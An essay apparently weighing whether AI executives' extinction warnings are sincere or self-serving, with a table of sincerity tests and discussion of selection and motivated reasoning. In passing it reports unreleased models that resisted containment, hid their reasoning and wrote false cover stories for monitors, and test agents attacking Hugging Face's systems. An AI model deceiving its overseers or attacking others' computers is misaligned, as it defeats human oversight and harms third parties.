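Philosophers have also examined the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the argument in two premises and a conclusion:

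1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they push for self-regulation, lets companies frame public discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

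The argument is valid, so its soundness depends on whether the premises are true. For each of the four effects, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success caused both the investment and the fear. Executives have a large influence on AI policy, but so have executives in the tobacco and energy industries, who usually played risks down. In 2024, California's governor signed several laws against deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed the bill on catastrophic risks. The second premise also assumes that attention to one danger must reduce attention to another, which is not always true.

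They conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported", though they accept that some distraction is possible. For example, removing bias from training data might do nothing to prevent extinction, so people with different fears may want to spend the same money differently.

This is a good answer to critics who treat distraction as obvious. But a lack of evidence for distraction doesn't show that it isn't happening, and the political examples come mostly from the United States. The analysis also covers all talk of existential risk, including that of academics, while critics complain mostly about executives. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, so the analysis has an interested author too.

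### Five tests

Someone who believes the warnings is more likely to pass each of the following tests than someone who merely finds them useful. The results are judgements, and some rest on little evidence.

| Case | Did the belief precede the incentive? | Does the request cost the speaker? | Do private words match public ones? | Do people without a stake agree? | Does the position move when interests move? |
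|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's founding | Yes | Musk's donations did, raising capital did not | On the danger, yes; on openness, only partly | On the danger, many; some opposed the company | Yes, towards secrecy and profit |
| Requests for regulation | Yes | Altman's licence, little at first; Amodei's power to block releases, more | Little evidence | On the danger, many; on the rules, divided | Altman's did; Amodei's requests became stricter as Anthropic grew |
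| Anthropic and xAI | Yes | Delaying the first Claude did, Musk's pause letter did not | Anthropic stressed a lasting lead to investors | On the danger, many; on adding developers, few | Yes, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause |
| China | For OpenAI, no; for others, unclear | Rarely | Little evidence | On the rivalry, yes; on data and exemptions, less | Each company's request suits its business |
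| Mythos Preview | Yes | Partly | Little evidence | Mostly, with exceptions | Possibly, after a rival caught up |
| Pacing the frontier | Yes | A little so far | Many staff seem more alarmed than executives | On slowing down, many; on a broad exemption, few | Too early to say |

By these tests, the fear of AI looks more sincere than the requests that came with it. Altman first warned about AI in February 2015, months before OpenAI was founded. That June he said publicly that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be "great companies" in the meantime. The joke is evidence that he held the belief early, but also that he saw the business opportunity almost as early, so the test cannot fully separate conviction from strategy.

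Few of the requests have required the speakers to sacrifice much. Chips, power stations, training data and legal exemptions are things a company would want even if AI were harmless. Amodei's proposal to let the government block training is an exception, because Anthropic would be among the first companies it covered. The clearest sacrifices were decisions rather than requests, such as Anthropic's refusal of the Defense Department's terms.

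The fight over California's SB 1047 doesn't fit either strategy or conviction well. Obsolete notes that Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed the bill, although the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the statement on extinction the year before. A company that wanted to capture regulation might have welcomed a law that smaller rivals would struggle with, and so might a company that feared catastrophe. The simplest explanation is that the companies did not want to be regulated.

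### What employees say in private

OpenAI's early emails show its founders worrying about AI among themselves. There is no comparable archive for Amodei or for Altman's recent decisions, so the best private evidence from 2026 comes from employees. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to describe the internal debates at both companies. It reports that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. In internal tests, those models had been difficult or impossible to contain, and some had hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

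This is hard to reconcile with the idea that executives exaggerate the danger to impress outsiders. If they did, people inside should be calmer than the public statements suggest, but many of these employees were more frightened. In about 2023, an employee at a leading AI company who had discussed the subject in "very private settings" told Lovely that they thought the founders' concern was usually genuine. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) rejects Coxon's forecast in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. But even he thinks the posts by Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for about three years, help show what people at those companies believe.

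However, the same report is stronger evidence of the staff's sincerity than of Altman's or Amodei's. Researchers told Mills they feared that their leaders would choose profits over safety, and several employees thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "[k]eeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Six days later it announced the delay to its next training run, a small step but one that an employee who doubted its leaders would have wanted.

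The most worried employees may be the most willing to talk to a reporter, and readers cannot tell how senior anonymous sources are. Reports of a secret model too powerful to release could hurt Anthropic's business, even if they are also excellent publicity. The company cannot sell a model it never releases, and investors who had just bought its shares would hardly want to hear that its best products might have to stay in the laboratory.

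### Outside support and changes of tone

People with nothing to gain from AI companies have given similar warnings. In 2023 Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission and a critic of large technology firms, put the chance that AI would kill everyone at about 15%, which she presented as optimistic. Hinton and Bengio have more expertise, and both became more outspoken when they had less reason to please the industry. Other independent experts, including Bender and Gary Marcus, think the extinction forecasts are wrong, so outside opinion does not settle the matter.

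The outsiders rarely support the conclusion that companies draw. Yudkowsky and Soares fear superintelligence more than Altman does, and they want everyone to stop building it. Bengio urges safety-minded staff to leave. A company that cites such people as proof that the danger is real leaves out what they think should be done about it.

The leaders' tone has changed several times. Altman said little about extinction when he testified to the Senate in May 2023, and that November he told an interviewer, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." Amodei wrote *Machines of Loving Grace* in 2024 partly to counter his reputation as a "doomer". Lovely attributes the change to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, which increased as the companies grew, though he acknowledges that the leaders may also have changed their minds as they saw how AI was developing.

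AI companies generally became less alarmist between 2023 and 2025, even as they needed more money. We would expect the opposite if fear were mainly a way to raise it. This is a problem for Serazio's argument, but it supports the broader suspicion that executives adjust what they emphasise to suit their position. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI's Chris Lehane criticised some of the public conversation about AI as "not necessarily responsible" about a week after someone allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. The alleged attack gave him an obvious reason to say so that had nothing to do with marketing.

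Warnings about AI's dangers returned in 2026, when the models had become more dangerous and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares. Either fact could explain the change. It will be easier to tell strategy from conviction if the companies face a long period in which warnings clearly drive away customers or investors, and their leaders have to decide whether to keep giving them.

### How sincere people end up with convenient beliefs

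The tests suggest that many of these people are sincere, but also that their conclusions tend to serve their own interests. Two familiar processes can produce this combination without anyone lying.

One explanation for the founders' shared belief is selection. Suppose that 100 equally well-informed people feared AI in 2015. Ninety concluded that nobody should build it, and ten concluded that they should build it before someone worse did. Only those ten would go on to found AI companies, while the others would write papers or work on something else. Anyone who interviewed the founders a decade later would find that they all sincerely believed careful people should build AI, and might mistake this for agreement among experts. In this example, funding went to the people whose beliefs led them to seek it, without corrupting anyone.

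Selection continues inside a company. People who think the company should not exist do not apply, and some employees who come to think so resign, as Coxon did. Employees who are comfortable with the strategy are probably more likely to be promoted. This selection is incomplete, as the employees who spoke to Mills show, but it would help explain why executives seem less alarmed than some of their staff.

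Ara points to a different kind of selection, observing that the most alarming claims come from people with ties to rationalism, an intellectual movement that has long discussed the dangers of superintelligence. Ara takes this as a reason to distrust the claims. A close community can talk itself into a mistake, but people worried about a problem also tend to seek each other out and study it, so the same pattern would appear if they were right.

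The other process is motivated reasoning, in which people demand less evidence for conclusions they want to reach than for those they do not. It is most effective when the evidence is ambiguous and each decision is small. A developer may plausibly argue for releasing a model because competitors have similar ones, then for training a better model because safety researchers need it, and then for weakening a promise because keeping it would leave less careful companies in the lead. Each argument might persuade a fair-minded outsider, but it is a warning sign when they all support what the developer already wants to do.

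An unbiased developer would sometimes find that its mission required it to become smaller or slower. By that standard, the record looks bad. Developers have made a few such decisions, including Anthropic's recent delay, but most of the important revisions allowed the company to keep competing. OpenAI's turn towards secrecy and outside investors, and Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, both left the companies freer to compete.

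Critics and deniers are also susceptible to motivated reasoning. A columnist who has called AI a fraud for years has reasons to overlook its improvements, and Huang has a financial reason not to conclude that AI is dangerous. So the possibility of bias doesn't show which side is right, but it is a reason to give extra weight to people whose conclusions go against their own interests, as Hinton and Bengio's did when they turned against part of their life's work.

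Sincere belief can be worrying too. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, thinks people who believe that humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do on the way. His example is the summer 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. He accuses OpenAI of removing restrictions from the agents and running them in a poorly secured environment because it was desperate to do well on a hacking test. OpenAI's plans to sell shares may have added to the pressure. But the more Newport talks to sources connected to the companies, the more he thinks that true belief drives their irresponsible behaviour. If he is right, a cynical executive might have acted more safely, out of concern about lawsuits.

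### Sincerity, truth and power

Newport thinks AI leaders are sincere and wrong, which shows why judging their motives doesn't settle whether they are right about AI. Whether a speaker is sincere, whether the claim is true and whether it justifies the power requested each need separate evidence.

A speaker's motives do not change how real the danger is, but they matter when outsiders cannot check the evidence themselves. Anyone can test a public model, but only a few people can examine the unreleased models that frightened the employees at Anthropic and OpenAI. The more evidence companies keep private, the more the public has to trust them about the danger, which is a good argument for outside evaluators.

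The sceptics' own claims also need checking. Newport wrote in September that nobody knows how to create superintelligent machines, and that it would take many key innovations beyond scaling. Two months later an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. That makes confident statements about what language models cannot do look risky, though it does not show that AI can surpass people at everything or escape their control. Seymour argues in Jacobin that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does, and that the theory of a hostile superintelligence depends on pretending otherwise. He may be right about the word "goal", but a chess program with no inner life still defends its queen because losing it makes winning harder, and an agent that attacks other people's computers to raise its score does damage whether or not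 it has goals of its own.

A warning can be sincere and true without showing who should have the power. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* asks why society should let private companies shape the human future, whether or not AI brings extinction. A real danger could justify a ban, public ownership or strict licensing as easily as more chips for the company that gave the warning. To justify its request, the company has to show that granting it would reduce the danger, that no one with less to gain could do the same work, and that someone could take the power back if the company was wrong.

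Some requests require much less trust than others. A law that lets the government test models and block dangerous ones could work even if Amodei did not believe his own essays, because inspectors would not have to rely on his good faith. Chip controls would slow Chinese developers whatever Anthropic's reasons for wanting them. A broad antitrust exemption, by contrast, would protect private agreements among competitors, and the public would have to trust that those agreements were about safety.
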